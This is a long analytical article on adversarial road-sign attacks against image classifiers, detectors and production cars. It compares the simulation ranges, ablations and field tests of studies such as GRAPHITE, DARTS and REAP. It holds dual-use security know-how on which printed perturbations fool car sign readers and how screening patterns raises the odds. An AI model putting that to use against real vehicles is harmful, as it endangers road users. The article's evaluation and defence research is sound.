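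The risk is greater in *GRAPHITE*, because the score guides its hard-label search. It is unclear from the published description whether the final scores come from new views. According to the code's README, the scripts for the comparison attacks load a file whose name suggests stored transformations, so at least those scripts could reuse one set. Hamon and Junklewitz found a 20-point drop when they changed the transformations, much more than the 4 or 5 points that chance would explain for one set of 100. Most of that drop is overfitting if their second set came from the same ranges, but if the second set was harder, the drop combines overfitting with the added difficulty.

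### Attacks made without transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much the transformations contribute by attacking 1,000 random signs from the GTSRB test data with and without transformations in the search. Without them, the standard method, by Carlini and Wagner, succeeded on 97.9% of the untransformed images but in only 46.7% of the simulated views. Including them raised these rates to 99.1% and 95.5%. The two kinds of perturbation were almost equally large, so the gain did not come from changing the signs more. They had also tuned the standard method to do as well as possible in the simulated views, so 46.7% is a generous figure for it.

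High-resolution pictures, which they used for attacks meant for printing, were harder to attack. They attacked 22 such pictures with 20 random targets each. Without random perspective and brightness in the search, the success rate was 31.9% on the untransformed pictures and 6.3% in the simulated views. With their chosen settings, the rates were 54.3% and 36.7%. Random views probably helped even on untransformed pictures because enlarging the 32×32 perturbation and shrinking it again is itself a slight transformation.

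The contrast is starker in *GRAPHITE*. Feng and colleagues adapted an existing digital attack that uses only the top label and ran it on 90 pairs of signs. It succeeded for all 90 on the exact image, but the average transform-robustness was 1.5%. The attack minimizes the distance to the point where the label changes, so its results lie just inside the target class, and almost any change of view can push them out. The search in *DARTS* also rewards a margin of confidence, which probably explains part of the gap between 1.5% and 46.7%, though the simulated views differ too.

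Requiring success in 80% of views raised the average to 80.0% for the 81 pairs that met the requirement. The scores varied by only 0.1 points because the search did not reward exceeding the threshold. But the perturbation grew from 24% of the image to 59%. Maximising transform-robustness directly produced 97.9%, but the perturbation covered 97% of the image, effectively replacing the sign with a picture of another one. A score therefore means little without the size of the perturbation. The final version of *GRAPHITE* averaged 77.8% while changing 16.6% of the image.

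### How many views the search needs

The number of views in the search is a separate choice from the number in the final score. Sitawarin and colleagues varied it on their high-resolution signs:

| Views in the search | Success, untransformed | Success, simulated views | Deterioration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 54.6% | 32.1% | 41.2% |
| 128 | 54.3% | 36.7% | 32.6% |
| 512 | 46.4% | 37.8% | 18.6% |

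Going from 32 to 128 views raised attack success in the simulated views by 4.6 points, and going from 128 to 512 raised it by another 1.2, a gain that may be due to chance. The deterioration rate improved much more between 128 and 512 views, but mainly because success on the untransformed picture fell. If that success had stayed at 54.3%, the deterioration rate would have been about 30%.

Feng and colleagues varied the number of views from 10 to 100 in steps of ten and tested all the resulting attacks under their default setting of 100. With more views, transform-robustness rose and the perturbations became smaller, which they attribute to a smoother objective. With 10 views, the score can change only in steps of ten points, so a small improvement often leaves it unchanged. Using more views also requires more queries, because each evaluation of the score takes one query to the classifier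 per view.

The most extreme test used a single view and removed patches of the image in random order instead of ranking them by importance. The average over all 1,806 pairs fell from 77.8% to 19.9%, and the number of queries fell from 126,000 to 572. Nearly all of the drop in the average comes from using one view, since random ordering with 100 views still gave 76.4%.

With one view, the score is either 0 or 1. The program can remove patches as long as the attack still succeeds in that view, and this left smaller perturbations, averaging 113 pixels instead of 170. The later stage adjusts colours by comparing scores before and after small random changes, and it would nearly always find no difference. Even so, 1,665 of the pairs worked in at least one of the test views.

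Ji and colleagues use only four views per step of their search, because more views improve robustness but increase the computation in proportion. If each step draws new views, a thousand steps still cover 4,000 of them, whereas a search that reuses one set of 100 covers only those 100. The gradient at each step is noisy, but the noise partly averages out over the steps. *GRAPHITE*'s search compares two scores directly, so it needs more views at a time.

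### The clean baseline

Some simulated views are so dark or oblique that the classifier would misread any sign in them. Its accuracy on unaltered signs shows how common such views are. In *GRAPHITE*, the classifier recognised the unaltered stop sign in 92% of the transformed views and the unaltered 80 km/h sign in 88%, although it labels 97.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

The baseline puts bounds on how many correct readings an attack changed. The 86% attack on the stop sign produced "speed limit 30" in 86 views, and the clean sign was read correctly in 92. If both figures come from the same 100 views, the perturbation turned a correct reading into the intended wrong one in at least 78 of them (86 + 92 − 100) and at most 86.

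An untargeted attack, such as Ji and colleagues', must be compared with the baseline because any wrong label counts as success. A clean stop sign with a baseline of 92% would give such an attack an 8% success rate with no perturbation. For a targeted attack, the equivalent baseline is how often the classifier gives the clean sign the target label. That rate was negligible for Athalye and colleagues' random targets, but it could be higher for road signs, which can resemble each other closely. One attack in *GRAPHITE* changes only 13 of 1,024 pixels and makes the classifier read the 80 km/h sign as 30 km/h in 97% of views. The classifier also misread the clean sign in 12% of views, but Feng and colleagues do not report which labels it gave. If it read "30" in some of those views, the attack needed no perturbation there.

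The target sign's baseline also matters. Of the ten signs that Feng and colleagues tabulate, one (apparently the sign that ends an overtaking ban) was classified correctly in only 73% of views. Attacks meant to make the other nine signs be classified as this one also succeeded in 73% of views on average, ranging from 61% to 83%. *GRAPHITE* starts from the target sign's colours, which probably explains why its imitations are about as hard to recognise as the original.

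## Parameter ranges in road-sign studies

A transform-robustness score is an average over chosen ranges, so tests that use the same models of angle, light and focus can differ greatly in difficulty. The table below compares the ranges. It includes those used by Athalye's team, who did not work on signs, as a general-purpose reference. *Query-Efficient Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Feng, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020) described the first version of the attack that became GRAPHITE, and several of its ranges later changed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) extended the method of *DARTS* to test the sign reader in a production car.

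| Study | Angle | Distance or scale | Crop or shift | Brightness | Blur | Views in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | ±22.5°, in the picture's plane | 0.9 to 1.4 times | any shift within bounds | add up to ±0.05 | none | not stated |
| Athalye and colleagues, printed objects | any rotation | 2.5 to 3.0, unit not stated | ±0.05, unit not stated | add up to ±0.15, multiply by 0.5 to 2; extra changes per colour channel | none | 40 per step |
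| Eykholt and colleagues | real photographs, plus distortions | real photographs | random crops | random changes | | |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | corner setting 0.07 | random resizing | none | add, setting 0.15 | none | 128 |
| Morgulis and colleagues | random 3×3 matrix | random resizing | none | multiply the brightness channel | none | 32 to 256 per step |
| Feng and colleagues, first version | ±50° about the vertical axis | 3 to 15 ft | crop size ±10% | γ from 1/3.5 to 3.5 | kernels 1, 5, 9, 13 | 1,000 |
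| Feng and colleagues, final version | ±50° about the vertical axis | base of 3 ft | size and shift ±3.125% | γ from 1/3.5 to 3.5 | kernels 1, 3, 5, 7 | 100 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | ±35° about two axes | | ±5 pixels | LAB lightness ±20% | motion blur, length not stated | |
| Ji and colleagues | random rotation | random scale | | random brightness and contrast | | 4 per step |

Blank cells mean there is no comparable figure. Yuan and colleagues' fluorescent-ink study also simulates motion blur of unstated length.

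The teams rarely explain where their numbers come from. Athalye and colleagues wanted their flat-image ranges to approximate the distortions of printing and photographing a picture, but cite no measurements. Sitawarin and colleagues wanted ranges that give realistic simulations, and then tuned their settings by how well the attack worked in simulation. Feng and colleagues give no source for ±50° or for 3.5. Only Eykholt's team and Hingun's benchmark, *REAP*, base the views they test on real photographs.

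### Comparing the units

Several columns mix different quantities that look alike. The ±22.5° in the first row is a rotation within the image plane, while the ±50° is a rotation of the sign about its post, so one can't be converted to the other.

*DARTS* doesn't define the unit of its corner setting. If the setting is the farthest that a corner may move, as a fraction of the image's width, then 0.07 can narrow the sign by at most 14%, which is how narrow a distant sign looks from 31°. On the same assumption, the two other values that Sitawarin and colleagues tried, 0.03 and 0.15, correspond to 20° and 46°. These angles are upper limits, because all four corners have to move inwards by the full amount to produce them, and in most random draws some corners move in and others out. For comparison, a viewing-angle range of ±35° narrows a distant sign by up to 18%, and ±50° by up to 36%.

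The near-infrared study's shift of ±5 pixels is proportionally larger in smaller images. Five pixels is 16% of the 32-pixel images in Zimmer's digital tests, which is five times the shift that *GRAPHITE* allows. In the physical tests, which use 224-pixel images, it is 2.2%, less than *GRAPHITE* allows.

A scale factor is also not interchangeable with a distance in feet. Athalye's team gave the classifier the rescaled picture without cropping it again, so the object took up more or less of the image. In *GRAPHITE*, the crop removes nearly all of the change in size but keeps the change in perspective.

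Brightness is easier to compare, because every operation can be applied to the same colour. Athalye's flat-image range moves a mid-grey of 0.5 to between 0.45 and 0.55, Zimmer's to between 0.40 and 0.61, the one in *DARTS* to between 0.35 and 0.65 (if the setting is the largest amount added or subtracted), and *GRAPHITE*'s to between 0.09 and 0.82. Athalye's range for printed objects can move the same grey below 0.2 or up to white, even before the changes to separate colour channels. *GRAPHITE* has the widest brightness range of the road-sign studies with published limits, at least for greys. It has the narrowest for white and pure blue, because a gamma change does not alter them.

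Morgulis and colleagues convert each picture to the YUV colour space, which separates brightness (Y) from colour (U and V), and multiply Y by a random factor. They argue that this imitates a change of light better than multiplying red, green and blue by the same factor, and that it introduces a nonlinearity. Neither claim seems right. Converting to YUV and back is linear, so scaling Y adds the same amount to all three colour channels, in proportion to the pixel's brightness, whereas more light multiplies the channels. The choice probably made little difference to their results, though, because the two operations are identical on greys, and the team attacked speed-limit signs, which are mostly black and white, with perturbations that they kept grey.

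The last column also needs care, because its numbers may not all count the same thing. Morgulis and colleagues describe the 128 transformations in *DARTS* as a set fixed before the search begins. Their own program draws a new batch of 32 at every step, which gives 96,000 views over 3,000 steps. If their description is right, their search was the more varied one, despite its smaller number in the table. They also found that batches of 32 to 256 gave similar results, which makes sense if the batches add up over the search.

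### How the ranges in GRAPHITE changed

Feng and colleagues narrowed the ranges for focus and cropping over several revisions of their paper, but kept the angle and gamma ranges the same. In the first version, the crop could be 10% too large or too small, about three pixels of the classifier's input, and the largest blur kernel was 13 pixels wide. An intermediate version cut the crop error to 3.125%, added random shifts of the same size, and used kernels 1, 5 and 9 pixels wide. The largest kernel in the final version is 7 pixels wide. Under OpenCV's default rule, the standard deviation of the strongest blur is 2.3 pixels in the first version and 1.4 in the final one.

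The researchers don't explain these changes or report a test comparing the old ranges with the new ones. The attack that turns a stop sign into "speed limit 30" scored 93.9% in the first version, 90% in the intermediate one and 86% in the final one, but the method for choosing which parts of the sign to cover also changed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the new ranges.

In the first version, Feng and colleagues explain that they based the "focal length" of 3 feet on how far the camera was from the sign in the original photograph. It is therefore a distance, as the projection formulas suggested. The program then placed the virtual camera 3 to 15 feet away and no more than 10 feet to the side. The sideways limit loosely ties angle to distance, since at 15 feet it rules out angles beyond about 40°.

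It also means that the first set of views included steep views with weak perspective. At 50°, the sideways limit allows a distance of up to 13 feet, from which the near edge of a 30-inch sign looks 1.16 times as tall as the far edge. From 40 feet the ratio would be 1.05, which is not much lower. The parameter table in the final version no longer lists the 15 feet, but the appendix still mentions "different viewing distances", so the program probably kept a range of distances.

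In the intermediate version, after finishing an attack on 100 views, Feng and colleagues scored it again on 1,000, and the two scores were often within 3% of each other. Chance alone produces differences of that size with 100 views, so if the 1,000 views were new, the search cannot have overfitted by much. Hamon and Junklewitz saw a drop of 20 points when they replaced the views. The rescoring suggests that most of that drop occurred because the replacement views were harder, although Hamon and Junklewitz's version of the attack followed gradients and may have overfitted more easily.

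### The angles a car's camera meets

The table shows how much of the ±50° range a driver's route past a sign covers, assuming the sign stands 4 metres to the side of the camera's path and faces straight back down the road. It gives the viewing angle at several distances, measured along the road. The last column gives the width of a 30-inch sign in the image from the earlier example's forward-facing camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image width of 1,920 pixels.

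| Distance along the road | Viewing angle | Width of the sign in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 5° | 15 pixels |
| 25 m | 9° | 30 pixels |
| 10 m | 22° | 76 pixels |
| 5 m | 39° | 152 pixels |
| 3.4 m | 50° | outside the picture |

The sign's centre leaves the picture at 4.2 metres, when the angle is 44°, so this camera never records the sign from 50°. A camera with a wider lens would have little time to record it from that angle, because at 50 km/h the car covers the stretch from 5 to 3.4 metres in about an eighth of a second.

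The frames also cluster at shallow angles. If they are evenly spaced from 25 metres to the point where the sign leaves the picture, 28% are taken at angles steeper than 22° and 13% at angles steeper than 30°. When angles are drawn uniformly between −50° and 50°, those shares are 56% and 40%. The gap would be wider if the frames started at 50 metres. A forward-facing camera would also record less narrowing of the sign than these angles suggest.

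Steep views occur on roads. A lorry may have twisted the sign on its post, a bend may bring the car towards it at a slant, or the car may have cameras that point sideways. A sign turned by 30° looks 30° slanted to a forward-facing camera at any distance. But none of these studies measured how often signs are twisted or how far, so it is unclear whether 50° is generous or about right for such cases.

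The simulated distances match real roads less well than the angles do. The first version's limits are 15 feet (4.6 metres) away and 10 feet (3 metres) to the side, so a car passing 4 metres to the side of a sign is never in a simulated position. This barely affects the sign's apparent shape. Seen at 22° from 10 metres down the road, the sign's near edge looks 1.03 times as tall as its far edge, compared with 1.06 times in the simulation's farthest view at the same angle, a difference of about one pixel in the classifier's input.

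It matters more for detail. If the sign filled the 300-pixel photograph that Feng and colleagues started from, it was 60 pixels wide at 15 feet, nearly twice what the classifier needs. In the example camera, the sign is less than 60 pixels wide at every distance beyond 13 metres. For most of a car's approach, the classifier therefore gets a coarser picture than in any of the simulated views.

### What happened when Sitawarin and colleagues changed the ranges

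Sitawarin and colleagues published an ablation, in which a method is rerun with one setting changed at a time. It tested 13 changes on high-resolution pictures of signs, and the table gives the runs relevant to choosing parameter ranges. The perturbation size is the sum of all the changes to the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image, so a size of 37.7 is an average change of 0.012 per value, or about three of the 255 steps in an image file.

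| Change from the chosen settings | Success, untransformed | Success, simulated views | Deterioration rate | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (corner 0.07, brightness 0.15) | 54.3% | 36.7% | 32.6% | 37.7 |
| No perspective or brightness changes | 31.9% | 6.3% | 80.4% | 31.9 |
| Corner 0.03 | 44.1% | 8.9% | 79.9% | 33.2 |
| Corner 0.15 | 51.8% | 44.9% | 13.3% | 43.7 |
| Brightness 0 | 52.6% | 34.6% | 34.2% | 36.6 |
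| Brightness 0.075 | 52.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 36.9 |
| Brightness 0.30 | 50.3% | 39.3% | 21.7% | 39.4 |
| Confidence margin halved | 48.2% | 28.6% | 40.7% | 32.9 |
| Confidence margin doubled | 59.7% | 50.9% | 14.7% | 50.5 |

The confidence margin is how far the target label's raw score has to lead the runner-up before the search stops rewarding a bigger lead. Two of the remaining runs changed the number of views and had perturbations of 35.4 and 35.8. The other three used a different formula to penalise the size of the perturbation and did worse, succeeding in 7.8% to 24.4% of simulated views.

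These results cannot be interpreted without knowing which views produced the scores. Sitawarin and colleagues apply random transformations in both the search and the scoring, but do not say whether the tuning changed the ranges for both. If each run had used its own ranges for both, a run with a wide range would have been scored on a harder test than a run with a narrow one.

The results suggest that switching off perspective and brightness changed only the search, not the scoring. If it had changed the scoring too, only the random resizing would have been left, and the researchers report that varying the resizing made no significant difference. Yet success fell from 31.9% to 6.3%. The run at corner setting 0.03 also supports this reading. It lost four fifths of its success, which should not happen if an attack is scored on the same mild range it trained on, especially since the run at 0.15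 lost only 13%. The scoring views were therefore probably the same for every row. Their range is unknown, but the chosen setting of 0.07 is the natural guess.

The conclusion depends on that guess. If the scoring used 0.07, then searching over views more extreme than any in the test improved the test result from 36.7% to 44.9%, which would be a reason to make the search range wider than the conditions of interest. If the scoring used 0.15 or more, the table shows only that a search does best when it covers all the views in the test, which is less surprising.

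Most of the gain from perspective changes comes between corner settings of 0.03 and 0.07. The number of free parameters may explain why. If the eight coordinates of the corners vary independently and uniformly, a range of 0.03 covers three sevenths of each coordinate's range at 0.07, but only (3/7)⁸ of the combinations, or about 0.1%. For a single angle, a range of ±20° covers 40% of ±50°. The 0.1% figure exaggerates the difference between the two corner settings, because an attack can work somewhat outside the range it trained on.

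Raising the brightness setting from 0 to 0.30 increased the success rate by less than five points. Every untransformed success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/392, which suggests that each row is based on 392 attacks. If so, the standard error of each row is at most 2.5 points, and part of the gain may be chance, even though the four values increase with brightness.

Larger ranges came with larger perturbations, but perturbation size alone does not seem to explain why the attacks became more robust. Two runs in the table have almost equal perturbations, 33.2 and 32.9. The run at 33.2, with a corner setting of 0.03, succeeded in 8.9% of simulated views. The run at 32.9, which kept the chosen ranges but halved the confidence margin, succeeded in 28.6%, so the wider range roughly tripled the success rate at about the same size. Size also matters, since doubling the confidence margin with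 the ranges unchanged produced the largest perturbation in the table and raised success to 50.9%, more than any change of range did.

### Wide ranges or narrow ones

The argument for wide ranges is that no simulation includes everything that can happen to a real sign, and a wide range for one effect can stand in for another that the program leaves out. For someone testing a classifier's safety, missing a real condition is also worse than including an unrealistic one, because a missed condition would lead the tester to conclude that a pattern is harmless when it works on the road.

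Wider ranges require larger perturbations. In *DARTS*, going from no transformations to a corner setting of 0.15 made them 37% larger. If the range is too wide, no perturbation within the size limit will work across all of it, and the failed search may make the classifier look safer than it is. Wide ranges also add many views to the average that no car will encounter. An attack's score then depends partly on whether it succeeds at 50°, for example, which is little evidence of how it would perform on the road.

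A simulated range can also include views in which the classifier misreads an unaltered sign. When Feng and colleagues photographed a clean stop sign for the first version of their paper, the classifier labelled it "yield" or "roundabout" in all ten photographs taken from 5 feet at 45° and 60°. The simulated range included the 45° position. For the final version, they dropped the 60° position from the field test but left the simulated range at ±50°. In that version, the classifier misread the clean sign in 8% of simulated views. A uniform draw from that range puts 10% of views beyond 45°, so steep angles may account for most of the errors, though the paper doesn't break them down by angle.

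In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Feng's team narrowed the ranges until the classifier classified clean images correctly in more than half of the views. They attacked PatchGuard, a defence whose classifier computes each internal feature from a small region of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features. With rotation reduced to ±10° and no lighting changes, the attack reached an average transform-robustness of 72.5% over 50 random pairs of classes.

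The adjustment was sensible, because a test in which most clean images fail is a poor measure of an attack. But a threshold of one half is lenient, given that the stop sign in *GRAPHITE* had a clean baseline of 92%. The 72.5% also doesn't measure the effect of lighting, so it can't be compared with the 77.8% that *GRAPHITE* averages on road signs.

A more serious problem is that this kind of calibration fits the test to the classifier. If a weak classifier misreads clean images at modest angles, its testers narrow the range, and it gets an easier test than a strong classifier would. If a car's camera does view signs at 30° and the classifier cannot read them there, the test should include that angle and count the misreadings as failures of the classifier, with or without an attack. Reporting the clean baseline next to the attack's score shows these failures, whereas narrowing the range hides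 them.

Feng and colleagues also narrowed their ranges because an attack was difficult, which is a less defensible reason. In the first version, they tried to make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, label a microwave as a CRT screen. They cut the angle to ±15°, the largest γ to 1.5 and the farthest distance to 5 feet because, they explain, the larger model and the many classes made the attack harder. Ranges chosen this way reflect the attack's abilities rather than the conditions in which anyone would photograph a microwave.

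In their work on number-plate readers, the simulation suits its purpose better. They simulated angles of up to 15° from a base distance of 10 feet and tested the printed version at 0° and 15° from 5 to 20 feet, so the simulated range matched the angles in the field test.

Much of the dispute goes away if the search and the scoring have separate ranges. The search range can be whatever width works. The scoring range determines what the score means, so it should reflect where signs stand on real roads, how far they are twisted, where the camera points and how many pixels it has. A study can also avoid committing to one range by reporting the success rate for each band of angles. Suppose an attack succeeds in 95% of views below 20°, 70% of those between 20° and 35°, and 20% of those beyond 35°. It scores 65% when averaged uniformly over ±50°, but 83% when weighted by the frames from a car that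 passes the sign 4 metres to the side, from 25 metres away until the sign leaves the picture.

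## How well simulated success predicts success on a real sign

Anyone who takes a transform-robustness of 80% to mean that a printed sign would fool a passing car about as often is making four assumptions:

- The simulated views include the conditions that the car will meet.
- Those conditions carry about the same weight in the average as they do on the road.
- The program reproduces what a printer and a camera do to the pattern.
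- The tested network responds as the car's own system would.

Any of the four assumptions can be false while the others are true, so a poor field result doesn't show which one is false. A good field result can also come from two errors that cancel out.

### Three printed stop signs

Feng and colleagues photographed each of their three printed stop-sign attacks 210 times, taking five photographs from each of the 14 positions described earlier in each of three kinds of light. They also filmed the sign while driving towards it in a private lot and classified every tenth frame. The table includes the "turn left ahead" attack, which failed largely because of its blue patch.

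| Target label | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% of 40 |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% of 39 |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% of 42 |

The classifier read the clean sign correctly in at least 95.7% of photographs in each kind of light. Feng and colleagues conclude from the first two attacks that transform-robustness "translates reasonably well into the physical world". That is hard to accept as a general rule given the third attack, which they report in an appendix. The pedestrians attack scored 79% in simulation and succeeded in 94% of all photographs, while the "turn left ahead" attack scored 80% in simulation and succeeded in 37%.

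Even for the two successful attacks, the photographs are weak evidence that the simulated views are realistic. The success rate was higher in the photographs than in simulation, but the choice of positions may fully explain the difference. Eleven of the 14 positions are within 15° of head-on and only one is beyond 30°, whereas 30% of the simulated views are within 15° and 40% are beyond 30°. Even if the simulation were perfect, an attack that always worked up to 43° and never beyond would score 86% in simulation and 93% in the photographs. A better check would be to simulate the same 14 positions and compare the results position by position.

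The same problem affects the drive-by test of the pedestrians attack. The attack succeeded in 82.1% of frames, which Feng and colleagues describe as right around the simulated 79%. A car driving towards a sign sees it mostly from shallow angles, so the two figures average over different views and their closeness may be a coincidence. Steep angles are unlikely to explain the seven frames where the attack failed, since the print had succeeded in all 70 outdoor photographs, including those from 45°. Distance is a likelier cause. The video probably began well beyond 40 feet, since the detector could not find the sign in some of the early frames. Motion blur is another possibility.

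The 630 photographs are also weaker evidence than 630 separate trials would be. Photographs from one session share the same light and the same print, so the set is closer to nine trials, one for each attack in each kind of light.

All three attacks had simulated scores between 79% and 86%, so these tests can't show whether an attack that scores 50% would do worse on a real sign. Printing the digital-only attack that scored 1.5% would have provided a useful contrast. The closest comparison is the early test by Lu's team, whose subtler single-view patterns had no effect on A4 prints, but that test used a different attack, network and printer. Hamon and Junklewitz saw that their printed patches were sensitive to camera position, which is also evidence against easy transfer to real signs.

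### Why the DARTS road tests look so good

Sitawarin and colleagues tested six signs on the road with a camera behind a car's windscreen. They printed the signs as 30-inch posters, two each of altered traffic signs, altered company logos, and blank signs with coloured shapes, and hung each poster two metres up a pole. The car approached from about 25 metres at 16 km/h, and the software processed every fifth frame, which allows at most about 34 classified frames per run. Among frames where the software detected a sign, the drive-by success rate is the share in which the classifier gave the target label. Over three runs, it averaged 92.8% for traffic signs, 52.5% for logos and 96.5% for blank signs.

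Each printed sign's result on the road should be compared with its own simulated score, not with the average for all simulated attacks of its kind. The simulated averages were 36.7% for 440 traffic-sign attacks and 65.1% for 140 logo attacks, but the researchers printed only two of each kind, which they chose because they had done well in simulation. Comparing the road results with these averages gives a misleading gain of 56 points for traffic-sign attacks and a misleading loss of 13 for logo attacks. Because the printed signs were chosen for consistent success, they presumably scored close to 100% in simulation. If so, the success rate on the road was about 7 points lower for the traffic signs and nearly half lower for the logos.

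Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the logo result was low because the chosen logo's target label was harder to reach. They also note that the printed traffic signs were speed limits altered to read as other speed limits, which may have made those attacks easier. With two signs of each kind, these details can determine the result.

The effect of selection is even clearer in a second analysis of the same videos. The researchers ran them through another network that was trained on the same data but not used to compute the patterns. This time they reported only the better of each pair of signs.

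| Kind of sign | Second network, simulated average | Second network, drive-by, better sign |
|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs | 6.1% | 96.7% |
| Altered logos | 12.6% | 32.7% |
| Blank signs with shapes | 6.0% | 97.7% |

A batch of signs that averages 6% success can evidently include one that works nearly all the time, so the average is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who tries many patterns and keeps the best. The drive-by rates come from hand-picked signs, so they don't show how well a typical pattern from the method would work.

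The counting method also slightly favours the attack because it leaves out frames in which the software found no sign. A poster that the software detected in only half of the frames could therefore still score 100%.

### Whole frames instead of cropped signs

In all these tests, the classifier received a picture containing one sign and little else. Later in 2017, Lu's team objected that success under these conditions is weak evidence about detectors, which have to find the sign as well as classify it. They tested the stickered stop signs from Eykholt's team on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and the signs fooled neither. They argued that cropping to the sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, so success on the crops doesn't show whether a pattern can withstand changes in either.

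Distance matters less for a classifier that receives a cropped image of the sign, because cropping and resizing keep the sign about the same size. A detector receives the whole frame, where the same sign may be 15 pixels wide or 500. It also has to find its own box around the sign, and the box is never exact. To fool a detector, a pattern therefore has to work at many sizes and in many slightly different boxes.

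The field tests in *GRAPHITE* illustrate the objection. Feng and colleagues got most of their crops from YOLOv3, a detector trained on photographs in which the stop sign is the only kind of road sign with its own label. Whenever YOLOv3 supplied a box, it had presumably labelled the altered sign a stop sign. A car that relied on that label would have read the sign correctly even in frames that counted as successes against the classifier.

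Lu's team also doubted that printed patterns could fool detectors at all, but before the end of 2017 they had produced altered stop signs that did. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN. They optimised the pattern over many of the detector's candidate boxes at once, and the detector misclassified their printed stop signs as other objects. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that both teams needed large perturbations.

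Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed measurements by distance in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt three "hiding attacks", which aim to stop a detector from finding the sign. The attacks came from a 2018 paper by Eykholt's team, Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and Jia and colleagues' *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They printed the altered stop signs, recorded them outdoors and ran each one through the detector it was made for. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

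| Distance | Eykholt's attack | Zhao's attack | Jia's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

Printed signs can fool detectors, but Lu's team were right that distance matters a great deal when the sign isn't cropped from the image first. Jia's attack works in most frames from under 10 metres and almost never from 15 to 20 metres. Some of the success at long range may not be due to the pattern, because detectors sometimes miss small, distant signs anyway. Testing an unaltered sign at each distance would show how often this happens.

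### What REAP found about simpler simulations

Hingun's benchmark, *REAP*, addresses the first two assumptions, coverage and weighting, by taking its views from street photographs. Steep angles and dim streets therefore count as often as they appear in the photographs, and nobody has to choose a range of angles or lighting.

Hingun's team found that patches were less of a threat than earlier work had suggested. They also concluded that an attack's success in simpler simulations does not predict how effective it is in practice, which directly challenges scores such as transform-robustness. However, the patches in *REAP* are digital too, so the team found a disagreement between two simulations. There are good reasons to trust the one based on real signs more, including the team's comparison of rendered patches with photographs of printed ones. But that comparison measured colours, not whether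 a detector was fooled, so it doesn't show that the benchmark's success rates would hold for printed patches.

### From a research network to a production car

Manufacturers don't publish the networks in their cars, so researchers can rarely check whether a test network is a good substitute. An attacker who can query the deployed system doesn't need a substitute. Feng and colleagues did this with OpenALPR, a number-plate reader, using only its outputs. They printed stickers for the borders of two expired plates and photographed each plate 40 times. OpenALPR misread one plate in 82.5% of its photographs and the other in 67.5%. For a sign reader built into a car, researchers usually compute the pattern on their own network and rely on it to transfer, which means it also fools a network it was not made for.

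Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of their altered speed-limit signs to transfer to a production car. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they first displayed about 1,500 signs on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres, at angles of up to 45° to either side. A different network from the one used to compute the patterns then classified the photographs. Each sign's score was the share of views in which this network misread the altered sign, counting only views in which it read the clean sign correctly. About 100 signs scored above 0.9, and the team chose some of these by hand to print.

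They then drove the car past the printed signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, over several hours and many laps, and recorded its readings from its internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring predictive value. A sign that fooled a substitute network in over 90% of real photographs had about a 40% chance of fooling this car. If the printed signs were typical of the 100 that passed screening, and none of the rejected signs would have worked, fewer than 3% of the original 1,500 could fool the car. But the team printed no low-scoring signs, so it is unknown whether the screening helped.

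Part of the drop from 90% to 40% comes from a change in what counted as success. Any wrong label counted on the television, but on the track the sign had to make the car display the target label or, as some signs unexpectedly did, freeze its sign reader for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign that the car ignored as a failed attack, though a driver who relies on the display would still miss the speed limit. The television is also an imperfect substitute for a printed sign because it emits its own light and uses no ink.

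### Thirty tests on four recent cars

Wang and colleagues later tested the three hiding attacks described above on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They computed each attack on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed versions for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars can read stop signs and three can read speed limits, which makes five combinations of car and sign, and 30 tests in all. For each test, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

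All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, it worked on all three tries. The overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for printed attacks on research detectors the attacks were not made for.

Both figures come from printed signs, so errors in simulating views can't explain the gap. The research detectors appear to have been poor substitutes for the systems in these cars. Results on those detectors didn't rank the attacks correctly. Jia's attack had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while Eykholt's had the lowest, 18.9%, and accounts for one of the two successes.

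It is uncertain how far the result generalises. Wang and colleagues estimate that it applies to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them. They also had to rebuild the attacks without the original code. On the detectors the attacks were made for, their versions did about as well as the originals in two cases and better in the third, so poor copies are probably not the main explanation for the result.

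The low speed may have made the signs harder to hide. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so its software gets about six times as many chances to find the sign at the lower speed. Suppose an attack fails if the software clearly recognises the sign for one second, and the attack independently prevents this in 90% of one-second periods. It would then succeed in 66% of approaches lasting four seconds but only 10% of those lasting 22.

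### How a car's memory changes the score

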